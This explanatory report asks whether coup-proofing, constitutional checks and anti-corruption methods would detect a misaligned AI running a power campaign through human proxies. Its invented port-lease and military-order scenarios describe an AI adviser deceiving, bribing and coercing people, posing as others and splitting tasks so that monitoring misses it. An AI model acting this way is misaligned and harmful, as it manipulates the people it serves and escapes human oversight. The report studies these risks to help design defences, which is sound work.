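# Would safeguards against coups and corruption catch a power campaign directed by an AI?

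## What an AI-directed campaign through people is, and how safeguards catch people

An AI-directed proxy campaign is a sustained effort to gain power that a misaligned AI system plans for its own ends and that people carry out, knowingly or not. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The power could be political office, money, military command, or control over infrastructure or over the training of later AI systems. Nobody has publicly documented a complete campaign of this kind, so most claims about one are inferences from human plots, experiments and smaller incidents.

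Governments and firms already have extensive systems for catching plotters. Police officers, auditors and counter-intelligence services look for people with a motive, trace payments, find out who has been meeting whom, and work back from the person who carried out an act to the person who ordered it. These methods developed around human plotters. If an AI system made the plan and people did the visible work, some of the methods would presumably still be effective, but it isn't obvious which.

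### The people who do the work

A proxy is a person whose acts serve the campaign. There are four kinds, depending on what gets the person to act:

- A paid proxy does a task for money or some other reward, such as a job or a share of power. He may know that the task is improper, or take it for ordinary freelance work.
- A deceived proxy acts on a false belief that the AI system planted, for instance through a forged order or a skewed forecast. She usually thinks she is doing her job.
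- A coerced proxy acts under a threat, such as exposure, dismissal or violence. He knows that something is wrong and has a strong reason to hide it.
- A persuaded proxy agrees with the goal as she understands it and would work for it unpaid.

Deception and persuasion can look alike, because a persuaded proxy may also not know who is organising her. A rough test is whether she would carry on if somebody corrected all her false beliefs about the task itself, though not about who is behind it. If she would, she was persuaded rather than deceived.

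The hidden principal is the party whose aims the proxies serve and whom investigators have not identified. In this report it is an AI system, whereas in human cases it might be a foreign intelligence service or a crime boss.

An invented case shows how the kinds can combine. A city wants to lease out its container terminal for thirty years, and the port authority uses an AI adviser to compare the bids. Nobody told the adviser to favour a bidder, but it aims to get the lease for Bidder A, whose plan would put the cranes, gates and customs paperwork under the same AI system with very little human sign-off. It gives the official in charge a risk assessment that marks down Bidder B on slanted but defensible assumptions. She has no time to rebuild the model, so she signs. Through a consultancy that consists of a website and an email address, the adviser also buys Bidder B's draft prices from an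 employee there, who suspects he shouldn't be selling them. When he gets nervous, the consultancy threatens to tell his boss, and the paid proxy becomes a coerced one. The adviser also poses by email as a volunteer for a residents' group that has complained for years about lorry fumes. It sends the group accurate, well-researched objections to Bidder B's new access road, which the group takes to the council. Bidder A wins the lease, and its managers, who did nothing wrong, know nothing about any of this.

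### What falls outside the definition

A person using AI to seize power is a different threat from a campaign directed by an AI. Tom Davidson (2025) separates the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labels a rough research note, to ask which would be worse. He thinks it is plausibly the human one. Forethought, the research organisation that published his note, also produced a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, and the accompanying summary compares the two threats. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI. In one, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself. In the other, a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for the group, so an investigator who finds a human at the top has found someone who is directing the plot.

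Influence that an AI system sought openly and lawfully would also fall outside the definition. Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, doubts that any single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow existing institutions by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to push for legal rights, take jobs, trade their labour for property and pursue their aims inside the existing order. Whether or not he is right, people dealing with such an AI would know whom they were dealing with, so there would be no hidden principal. The port residents are close to this line because they break no law, their objections are accurate, and the only false thing in their part of the story is the volunteer.

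### Where the idea comes from

Early accounts of AI takeover describe only parts of an AI-directed campaign through people. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to a workshop of researchers, Paul Christiano (2023) describes a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code and do most trades. People still act in these domains, but they rely on AI systems to explain what is happening and give strategic advice. Other AI systems do most of the monitoring. A single misbehaving system is not much of a threat there, because the others would oppose it or alert a human. Christiano worries that many systems could share the same flaw and all find, at about the same time, that a joint takeover would work. He put the talk's conclusions at tens of percent likely rather than very likely.

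Christiano describes a world in which the port official who cannot check her adviser's model would be ordinary, but he does not describe an AI system recruiting people. The closest he comes is a darkly comic aside in which a language model threatens the family of a person about to give it a bad rating, which would be coercion in the sense used here.

In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody, and he explicitly sets subtle manipulation aside. His argument rests largely on the number of AIs. If AIs with human-like skills wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as humans, he wrote, "we've got a civilization-level problem." One reply, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, accepts that a takeover is plausible but doubts that huge numbers of copies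 are critical to the conclusion. Its author, who claims no specialist knowledge, also questions how useful hundreds of millions of new AI workers would be outside certain sectors.

Human proxies would fill some of that gap, because they have signatures, security badges, votes and hands that an AI system may lack. An AI strong enough to win outright would have less need for them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes the general point that classic arguments tend to assume an easy takeover, and that an AI's choices involve more complicated trade-offs if takeover isn't easy. A weaker AI could work through people, though one of them might reveal the plan.

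### The divide-and-rule claim

The claim tested here comes from the online discussion of Forethought's report. The worry was that work against human power grabs might make an AI takeover more likely. One participant, defending the report, replied that such work usually makes a takeover less likely. The participant argued that a classic strategy for a misaligned AI is to "divide and rule" by offering greedy people a chance to increase their own power, gaining influence itself in the process. Processes that stop people from seeking power illegitimately would therefore also hinder the AI.

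There is a good argument for part of this. A would-be usurper is an unusually useful proxy for an AI because he has reasons to switch off the checks on it. The same participant said such a person might, among other things, train AI systems to conceal secret loyalties from auditors and carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research, made the similar point in the discussion that someone attempting an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily have other people monitor it, since most people would oppose the coup. If ordinary safeguards stop the usurper early, they also remove an opportunity for the AI to gain power.

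But the argument covers only proxies who want power for themselves. Nobody in the port case does. The official wants to finish her evaluation, the employee wants extra money and then wants to keep his job, and the residents want cleaner air.

The participant's historical precedent has the same gap. He offered the Conquistadors, somewhat tentatively, as a case of divide and rule. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* recounts how Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons and conquered an empire of several million. His force grew as he gained local allies who resented Aztec rule, and he later took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. This is decent evidence that a small outside party can win by exploiting other people's divisions. However, the allies were motivated by a grievance, which a process for restraining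 greedy people would not have addressed. Cortés was also visible to his opponents, so his case doesn't show whether anyone would have found a conqueror whose existence they didn't suspect.

The participants saw limits to the overlap between the two kinds of safeguard. Alignment audits, one of the measures the report's defender favoured, would plausibly help against both human and AI plotters. But he guessed that a single centralised AI project would raise the risk of a human takeover and lower the risk from misalignment. Finnveden expected the effect to vary a lot between measures, and thought some might increase the AI risk.

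The comment claims only that safeguards would make the AI's strategy harder, not that anyone would discover the AI.

Another exchange in the discussion shows why discovery could fail even after an arrest. Finnveden had suggested that a successful AI-enabled coup would be some evidence that alignment was working, since the AIs had handed power back to the person who asked for it. The reply was that a misaligned AI that had found it convenient to use people to take over a country might keep using them until some later point. "Yeah, I suppose," Finnveden answered. He then asked whether it would count as a human takeover or an AI takeover if the AIs were almost certain to end up in control but, for the time being, kept a human leader in place who believed he was in charge.

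The campaign is AI-directed under the definition above, because the plan serves the AI's aims and the leader is a proxy. An investigator would have trouble seeing this, because the leader has ambition, visible gains and fellow conspirators. The case against him looks complete, and nothing in it obviously points to the AI.

### What investigators look for

Four things usually give human plotters away. The first is a motive, such as greed, grievance, ideology or divided loyalty, which is why vetting officers ask about debts and foreign ties. The second is the payments, promotions or contracts that end up with the people who arranged the wrongdoing. Third, plotters have to coordinate in secret, and their meetings and messages give informers something to report. Fourth, there is usually a principal who gave the orders and stands to gain, and a subordinate can name that person in return for a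 lighter sentence.

The port case contains some of each, but in places that mislead investigators. The employee has a motive and an unexplained fee, and a competent security team at Bidder B might well catch him. The official has no improper motive. The local paper has reported the residents' motive for years. Bidder A gets the largest visible benefit, so investigators who ask who gained will be led to a company that took no part. The AI gains control over the terminal's systems, which doesn't appear in any bank account.

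An AI-directed campaign probably differs most from a human plot in how it coordinates people. Christiano compares a joint AI takeover to a revolt or coup, which people have reason to join only if they expect others to join too. Human conspirators therefore need to sound each other out, which is dangerous. Proxies who don't know about the campaign don't need that reassurance. The official, the employee and the residents never meet, and each exchanges unremarkable messages with what looks like a different party. However, those messages and the adviser's own logs are records. People disagree about whether such a campaign would, on balance, be easier or harder to detect than a human one.

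A motive-dependent safeguard works by finding a human reason for wrongdoing. Examples include background checks, conflict-of-interest declarations and searches for unexplained wealth. A motive-neutral safeguard blocks or flags an act regardless of who wants it or why. Examples include vetoes, spending limits and two-person rules, which prevent anyone from taking a sensitive step alone. Many procedures combine the two. An audit, for example, is motive-neutral when the auditor checks that invoices match deliveries, but becomes motive-dependent if she then asks who profited from a mismatch.

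Motive-neutral safeguards should hold up better against an AI system, and in the port case they could. If a second official had to score the bids again from the original documents, he might well notice the slanted assumptions, whether they came from a bribe, a mistake or a misaligned adviser. But he would have to do the work himself. If he put the documents through the same adviser, nobody would have checked the bids independently. In the world that Christiano describes, where people depend on AI systems to understand their own fields, an independent second opinion could become hard to get. A second scoring would also do nothing about the residents' group, since a city shouldn't block accurate objections to a road.

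### Notice, trace and stop

"Catching" a campaign can mean three separate things: noticing that something is wrong, tracing the campaign to the AI system behind it, or stopping it. Stopping the campaign takes more than undoing one of its results.

Success at noticing, tracing or stopping a campaign does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose Bidder B notices that its prices have leaked. The police find the employee and the payments, conclude that Bidder A paid for the information, and the city cancels the award. That would be a success by the ordinary standards of an anti-corruption case, but the adviser would still be in place to evaluate the next round of bids. To trace the campaign, somebody would have to show that the consultancy, the helpful volunteer and the port authority's own software were the same system. A campaign can also be stopped without being traced. If the authority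 drops the adviser for an unrelated reason, such as cost, and the campaign depended on that one deployment, it ends without anyone having known about it.

Tracing a campaign to an AI doesn't guarantee stopping it either. Other copies of the system may be running elsewhere, and correcting the one that got caught may not remove its aim. Christiano raises the second problem for training in general. If a system gets a low reward whenever humans detect its bad behaviour, it could learn to behave well, or it could learn to avoid only the kinds of bad behaviour that humans are likely to detect. He considers it unclear which it would learn. The port authority would have the same trouble telling which its adviser had learned, even if the corrected adviser turned in one fair assessment after another.

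## Coup-proofing and the discovery of coup plots

A coup is a quick seizure of the state by a small group already inside it. Rulers who took power that way tend to worry about the next attempt, and some have built large systems to prevent one. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) studied three of these systems, in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. He defined coup-proofing as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Few democracies would want to copy these three regimes, but they make a demanding test case because they spent heavily on detecting plots and were willing to watch almost everybody. If their methods would miss an AI-directed campaign, milder versions probably would too.

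### How three regimes guarded against their own officers

Quinlivan counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful. He counts fifteen successful coups in Syria alone between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970 and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq since 1979, had also stayed in power despite a crushing military defeat.

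Both men gave the posts that matter most in a coup to members of their own family, tribe or religious community. The ruling Baath Party kept files on the tribal associations of every member, and Saddam used these files to put trusted associates in key positions and move doubtful ones to less important ones. He also married two of his daughters to important officials. Ibn Saud, the founder of the Saudi state, had married into the families of defeated opponents, which let him keep watch on them.

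However, a ruler has a limited supply of relatives and members of his own community to recruit. Asad's community, the Alawites, made up about 12% of Syrians. Men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4% of the population, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. That is plenty for a quiet country, but Quinlivan puts the requirement in a place like Ulster during its conflict at as many as 20 per 1,000. Iraq's Republican Guard reached the same limit as it grew from roughly one brigade at the start of the war with Iran in 1980 to 28 brigades. By then the regime had to recruit from many communities and find other ways of screening and motivating the men.

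Iraq's Republican Guard was a parallel military, a second armed force that answers to the ruler outside the defence ministry's chain of command. Such a force has to be loyal, well armed and close enough to fight whatever units reach the palace, but it doesn't have to be able to win a civil war. The Saudis put the main garrisons of their National Guard between the capital and the regular army. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein formed a Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting him from the ordinary Republican Guard.

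Rulers also set up several security agencies with overlapping duties, which watch the army and one another and report separately to the ruler. In June 1973, Iraq's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, attempted a coup. He was badly organised and had little political support, but he nearly succeeded because he ran the one agency that might have caught him. Iraq then added more agencies. By the late 1990s, its Military Security Service had about 5,000 people, enough to put agents in every formation and at every level of the forces. The agencies also used cash, privileges and threats to recruit informers throughout the population.

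Quinlivan's fourth and more surprising measure is that these regimes trained their regular officers well. A skilled officer has a realistic idea of how much force he would need to beat the palace guard, so he brings more units into the plot and exchanges more messages with them. Quinlivan argues that each extra message makes discovery more likely. The last item on his list is the money to pay for all these measures, most of which came from oil in Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

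### Why plotters need other people to believe in them

Coup-makers have to win over many officers who took no part in the planning. *Seizing Power* (Singh 2014) draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by matching what the others do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* summarizes his argument that soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

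A colonel whose tanks are an hour from the capital keeps his rank if he backs the winner of a coup, and may be shot if he backs the loser. He therefore has a strong reason to do whatever he expects the other commanders to do, whether he likes the president or loathes him. If the other commanders reason the same way, a shared expectation that the army will join the coup, or that it will stay loyal, can be self-fulfilling.

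The plotters must therefore recruit enough people in secret to begin the coup, and then quickly persuade everybody else that it has already succeeded. Informers and rival agencies target the secret recruitment. A parallel military mostly matters later, because a visible force that is ready to fight makes it harder to believe that the plotters have won.

### What the evidence says about prevention

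Quinlivan chose his three regimes because they had survived, so his study can't show how often the same measures failed elsewhere. Larger datasets help estimate that failure rate.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged fourteen earlier lists of coups and checked the doubtful entries against press reports. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive, and count it as successful if they hold power for at least seven days. By this definition, there were 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and 227 (49.7%) succeeded, so a plot that reached open action had about even odds. Attempts became rarer over the period but have continued since. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020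 and 2025, and Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger to their data on 29 August 2026.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) examines counterbalancing, the practice of balancing the army with other security forces. It is the most useful study here because it separates the effect on coup attempts from the effect on their success. It combines new data on the security forces of many countries over time with sixteen case studies. Counterbalancing made attempts less likely to succeed, but it was not associated with fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), an interview about De Bruin's later book, gives a reason: rival forces create resentment in the army, which can provoke a coup.

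De Bruin also tested how counterbalancing works. She found that it mainly gives some soldiers a reason to resist once the coup has begun, rather than making plotting harder by forcing plotters to coordinate across more organisations. This partly weakens the case for Quinlivan's emphasis on coordination, at least for parallel forces. Her result doesn't cover informers or security agencies, which may well work as he describes.

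*The Myth of Coup-proofing* is more sceptical still. Using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, it accepts that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives rulers time, but finds that the general risk of a coup stays high even for rulers who last for decades. If that is right, long reigns like Asad's are weaker evidence that coup-proofing works than they seem.

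### How plots come to light

Researchers seem to have counted coups much more carefully than they have studied how plots leak. Powell and Thyne sensibly leave out plots and rumours, because the press often misses them and governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. They give the example of Haiti, where the government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot, and nobody can tell whether the officers would have acted.

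The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. These figures don't show what share of plots the authorities catch before an attempt, because the list omits plots that were neither discovered nor launched, and some of the recorded conspiracies may have been fictions. The line between a conspiracy and an attempt can also be unclear. The Cline Center first listed an event in Brazil in December 2022 as an attempted coup and later changed it to a conspiracy. Another dataset, described in the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015), separates thwarted plots from merely alleged ones, though it takes both from statements by government officials.

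Quinlivan's description of the Iraqi agencies is some of the better evidence on how plots are discovered, though it shows what the agencies were set up to do rather than how often they succeeded. An agency may discover a plot because an informer is in the room, a plotter loses his nerve and confesses, or an agent notices two commanders meeting for no obvious reason. All three depend on somebody knowing about the plot or on plotters contacting one another.

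### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose that each person who knows about a plot has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, whether through betrayal, carelessness or bad luck. The 5% is invented to show how the risk grows with the number of people. The chance that all *n* people keep the secret is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 30 plotters, it is 79%. If only 3 of the 30 know the aim, and the other 27 can give nothing away, it falls to 14%.

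The formula assumes that each plotter's chance of exposing the plot is independent of the others'. Real plotters share barracks, relatives and fears, so these chances tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the group is equally likely to be a tight one, in which each member has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, or a shaky one, in which each has a 9% chance. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 30 exposes the plot drops from 79% to 60%. Plotters benefit from recruiting relatives for the same reason that rulers do.

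A more serious objection is that people who don't know the aim can still report an odd request. A driver told to leave a truck outside a ministry at midnight may mention it to somebody. If each of the 27 uninformed recruits has a 1% chance of making a report that the authorities take seriously, the total risk rises from 14% to 35%.

An AI system could go further than a human organiser and run the plot with no informed people. The table adds two such cases to the ones above and treats everyone's chances as independent.

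| People who know the aim (5% each) | People who don't | Chance that each of those reports something odd | Chance of at least one leak or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | – | 79% |
| 3 | 27 | 0% | 14% |
| 3 | 27 | 1% | 35% |
| 0 | 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 95% |

The last row matters because an AI system could probably manage far more people than a human plotter could, and might try to. Splitting the work into 300 harmless-looking tasks makes each task less suspicious, but it also means that 300 people might ask what their task was for. Keeping everyone ignorant hides a plot better than using a small circle of trusted plotters only if the tasks look ordinary.

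If all 30 people in a human plot had to talk to one another, an agency could notice any of 435 pairs of contacts, compared with 30 if each person dealt only with a single organiser. Human plots use this second arrangement too, but it means every plotter can identify the organiser. In an AI-directed campaign, each proxy might know a different invented contact.

A leak from an informed plotter is also more useful to an investigator, because the plotter can describe the aim and name the others, whereas the driver can only describe a truck. The driver's report might alert the investigator that something was wrong, but tracing the campaign would take many such reports and someone to connect them.

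### The officer who believes he serves the ruler

To see how these measures apply to an AI principal, suppose a president's office uses an AI system to draft and send military orders. The system would prefer to have the vice-president in office, because he leaves more decisions to it. One evening it orders a colonel to close the state broadcaster to all visitors, including ministers, because of a suspected attack. It tells a signals officer to cut the president's telephone lines for urgent security work. It orders the commander of the palace guard to move the president to a bunker and keep everybody away from him. The three officers don't speak to each other, and each believes he is protecting the president.

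Loyalty screening would find nothing wrong with any of them. Saddam's files would show the right tribe and the right friends. If an interrogator asked the colonel whether he was plotting against the president, he would honestly say no. Screening is a motive-dependent safeguard, and it selects for the loyalty that motivates him. It may make things worse, since an officer who disliked the president might have been slower to defend him.

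Screening should still catch an officer who takes bribes or has a grievance, which would remove some of the paid and persuaded proxies an AI system might otherwise use. That would push the system towards deceiving loyal people, whose checks could expose the deception. For example, the guard commander could ask the president, who is standing in front of him, whether he wants to go to the bunker.

Officers' ability to check an order depends on how the ruler communicates. Quinlivan cites an observer's account that Asad dealt with subordinates mainly by telephoning them and accepted calls from only perhaps three or four security chiefs. That presumably made it hard for plotters to reach him. It would also have made it hard for most officers to call back and confirm an order, which would be a serious weakness against an AI system that could imitate his voice. Apart from any loyalty it indicates,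 a family tie might still help, because a cousin in a key post could confirm the order with the ruler in person.

### Rival forces and rival agencies

A parallel military comes closer to being a safeguard that works whatever the plotters' motives. Its soldiers block the road to the palace whether the approaching column serves an ambitious general or an AI system. De Bruin's finding is encouraging here, because soldiers can resist a coup that has begun even if nobody discovered the plot. The separate chain of command also helps, because an AI system trying to fool both the army and the parallel force would have to keep two sets of false orders consistent.

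That advantage mostly disappears if both chains of command use the same AI system for their staff work. Worse, the system could tell each force that the other was about to attempt a coup, and both would then move on the capital to defend the president.

A similar standoff has happened without any AI. Asad fell ill in late 1983 and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded a parallel force of four brigades, wanted to succeed him. Units loyal to Asad deployed in Damascus on 26 February 1984, and the two sides faced off for more than a month. The confrontation ended only after the brothers met face to face and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority. Rifaat's ambitions seem to have been real, and an invented threat might be easier to clear up, but the two commanders would still have to meet, or at least talk through a channel that the AI system didn't control.

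De Bruin also found, however, that a new security force raises the odds of a coup attempt in its first year. If so, a ruler who creates one to guard against AI-directed plots could give such a plot the resentful officers it would need.

Overlapping security agencies are probably the hardest measure to judge. Kzar's attempt shows the danger of relying on a single agency, and the same danger applies to a government that relies on one AI system for its intelligence. With several agencies, a false report from one can be checked against reports from the others. But agents watching for secret meetings would see none between the colonel, the signals officer and the guard commander. An informer in the barracks could pass on only gossip about strange orders, and such orders may be common in a tense capital.

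An agency might also readily accept fabricated evidence of a human conspiracy from an AI system, since governments sometimes benefit from invented plots. Harvey Kebschull, whom Powell and Thyne quote, called some alleged plots "deliberately contrived nonsense" that served the regime's purposes. An AI system could invent a plot to have an inconvenient officer removed, and the agency would record the removal as a success.

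Professional training also has a mixed effect. Quinlivan argues that skilled officers need detailed plans and must coordinate them, which exposes them to the security services. An AI planner could keep the whole plan to itself and send each unit only its own part. But a well-trained officer is more likely to notice that an order makes no military sense.

### Why the seizure itself is hard to hide

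Eventually somebody has to claim power. In the example, the vice-president announces that he is taking over, and every commander in the country has to decide whether to obey him. This is Singh's coordination game, and the three officers now have information they previously lacked. If the president is alive and objects, the colonel at the broadcaster learns that he has been helping to overthrow the man he meant to protect. He could then stop cooperating and use his soldiers to resist the takeover.

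A human coup has a core of people who know the aim, expect to share the rewards, and continue when others hesitate. A campaign whose proxies all believed something false would have no such core. It could be very hard to notice during preparation and then collapse within hours of the announcement.

De Bruin cautions that plotters who coordinate extensively in advance may not need visible troop movements. They can "simply announce that they have taken power," she writes in a passage from her book that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. But this coordination requires commanders to agree beforehand to support the new government, so the 5% chance for each informed plotter applies again. An AI system would have to either tell enough officers in advance and risk a leak, or tell nobody and risk confusion and resistance on the day.

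The AI might avoid the choice if it controlled what the commanders heard. In a coordination game, each commander acts on what he believes the others are doing. A system that ran the military's communications could tell each commander that all the rest had accepted the vice-president, and block the president's denials. Some might then join before they could check. The deception would have to last until enough commanders had committed, and one commander could expose it by calling a friend in another garrison on a private telephone.

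The AI system could also avoid openly seizing power. Powell and Thyne removed 45 candidate events from their list of coups because the attempt to remove the leader was legal, and another 52 because the sitting leader was the one seizing extra power. Suppose the AI system uses altered test results to persuade the president's doctors that he can no longer govern, and the vice-president takes over under the constitution. The palace guard would accept its new commander-in-chief, and the parallel military would have no troop movements to resist. The outcome would depend on whether a court or parliament asked for a second medical opinion.

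## Constitutional checks and balances

A court or parliament can ask for a second medical opinion because many constitutions give several bodies a say in who governs. The best-known account of why this protects a country is *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both claimed to have written it, though evidence in the text favours Madison.

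Madison wanted to stop the legislature, the executive and the courts from absorbing one another's powers, and he thought written limits would not be enough. He argued that each branch should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and no branch should control another's pay. Ideally, the people would fill all the highest offices through channels that had no communication with one another. He allowed exceptions, mainly for judges, who need special qualifications.

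Madison argued that officeholders also need the constitutional means and personal motives to defend themselves, so that ambition would "counteract ambition."

### Powers and the will to use them

Constitutional safeguards such as vetoes, judicial review, audits and elections are mostly motive-neutral, so people can use them without suspecting an AI system, but someone has to want to use them. Madison doubted that even an absolute veto would be enough, because a president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He relied on self-interest to motivate officials to use their powers, as when a president fights a bill that weakens the presidency because he would lose by it.

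Unlike loyalty screening, Madison's design doesn't require the attacker to have a human motive, because it relies on officeholders to defend their own powers out of self-interest. But they must notice that they are losing power. Suppose a law lets ministries use an AI system to divide up their budgets. Ministers still sign the budgets, parliament still votes on them and the courts can still hear complaints. No office loses any formal power, so no officeholder has an obvious reason to oppose the law.

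Vetoes can also help an AI system that already has what it wants. It might have to win over three bodies to pass a new law, but winning over one could be enough to block a law that would restrict it.

### One adviser for three rivals

The legislature, the president and the constitutional court may be real rivals, but their staff could all ask the same AI model to summarise measures and point out problems. The model would then link the branches that Madison wanted to keep separate, even if they never spoke to each other.

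Suppose each of three bodies, deciding independently, would pass a certain kind of bad measure half the time. All three would then pass it 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all three instead follow one adviser that is wrong about such measures half the time, they all pass it 50% of the time, and the second and third approvals add no protection.

Officials will sometimes ignore the adviser. Let *w* be the chance that a body follows it on a given measure, and assume the body otherwise decides for itself. Each body then passes the bad measure with probability (1 + *w*)/2 when the adviser recommends it and (1 − *w*)/2 when the adviser opposes it. The chance that all three bodies pass it is the average of the cubes of these probabilities, (1 + 3*w*²)/8.

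That formula applies to an honest adviser that makes mistakes. A misaligned adviser that wanted the measure to pass would recommend it every time, so it would pass with probability ((1 + *w*)/2)³.

| How often each body follows the adviser | Honest adviser, wrong half the time | Adviser that wants the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 42.2% |
| 80% | 36.5% | 72.9% |
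| Always | 50% | 100% |

The starting figure of one half is invented, and real institutions catch some bad measures much more often than others. The right-hand column is more worrying, because an adviser could earn a high *w* by giving excellent advice on everything else.

An AI adviser can also influence a decision before anybody votes, by shaping the options that people see. The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls this agenda control in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). A veto offers little protection against it, because a president can reject every option he is given but can't choose one he has never heard of.

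Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled the problem with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They added AIs to the groups whose agreement settles a decision and tracked how the balance between humans and AIs changed. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. A falling override rate would be hard to interpret, since the advice might have improved or the officials might have stopped checking it. Boudreaux says there has been no way to assess how a new model affects human decision-making, and his team is developing "agency audits" to do this. For now, any value of *w* for a real parliament, court or ministry is largely a guess.

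### Whether different models make different mistakes

The obvious remedy is for each body to use a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they compared answers only on the questions that both got wrong, because two good models will often agree by both being right.

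On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

Whether two models came from the same company made a fairly small difference to how often they agreed on wrong answers. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. So a parliament and a ministry could buy from different suppliers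 and still get nearly identical advice.

A hiring simulation in the same study comes closer to a series of constitutional checks. Up to 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 employers had ranked people independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by all of them. If all 20 had used the same language model, they would have interviewed the same quarter and rejected the other 75%. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all of them. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole gap between 0.3% and 20%.

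Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the answers of others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves because they counted shared mistakes as correct. An auditor who uses one model to check another's advice could have the same problem.

Kim and colleagues cite two studies from about the same time as theirs that reached similar results. One also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Neither study is a later replication, and the models involved are older than those on sale in late 2026.

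More importantly, all this concerns mistakes rather than aims. Two models can get the same exam question wrong without sharing an aim, such as having a particular company run a port. Using separate suppliers should therefore protect better against a single misaligned adviser than against a mistake that many models share. The exception is the case that worries Christiano, in which many systems have the same flaw.

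### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced what he called the world's first AI minister, Diella, which had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use government services. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama assigned it to oversee public procurement and said that it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He later told the New York Times that Albania was a country of cousins, whereas technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported the remark in its coverage of a lawsuit by the actress whose face and voice Diella uses.

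Rama's argument is entirely about human motives. A program has no relatives to favour, but the adviser in the port case didn't need that motive. Madison had considered a similar proposal to protect minorities by creating a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this protection was precarious, because such a power might take the wrong side or turn against everybody.

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built the chatbot with Microsoft and reports directly to Rama, as Nicole Anliker wrote in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. In December 2025, special prosecutors placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of belonging to a criminal group that rigged public tenders.

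IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) describes allegations of cash in wine boxes and the suspected kidnapping of a businessman to make him drop his appeals against tender decisions. Prosecutors had charged several people by August 2026, but none was under indictment, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Later that month, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). Whatever the courts decide, the alleged scheme involves payments, beneficiaries and frightened competitors, which investigators know how to look for.

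Diella has survived a constitutional challenge too. Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers acted as a check on the government, much as Madison intended rivals to do, by asking the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the judges concluded the lawmakers' chosen grounds didn't allow them to review the appointment, so they didn't confirm that it was constitutional.

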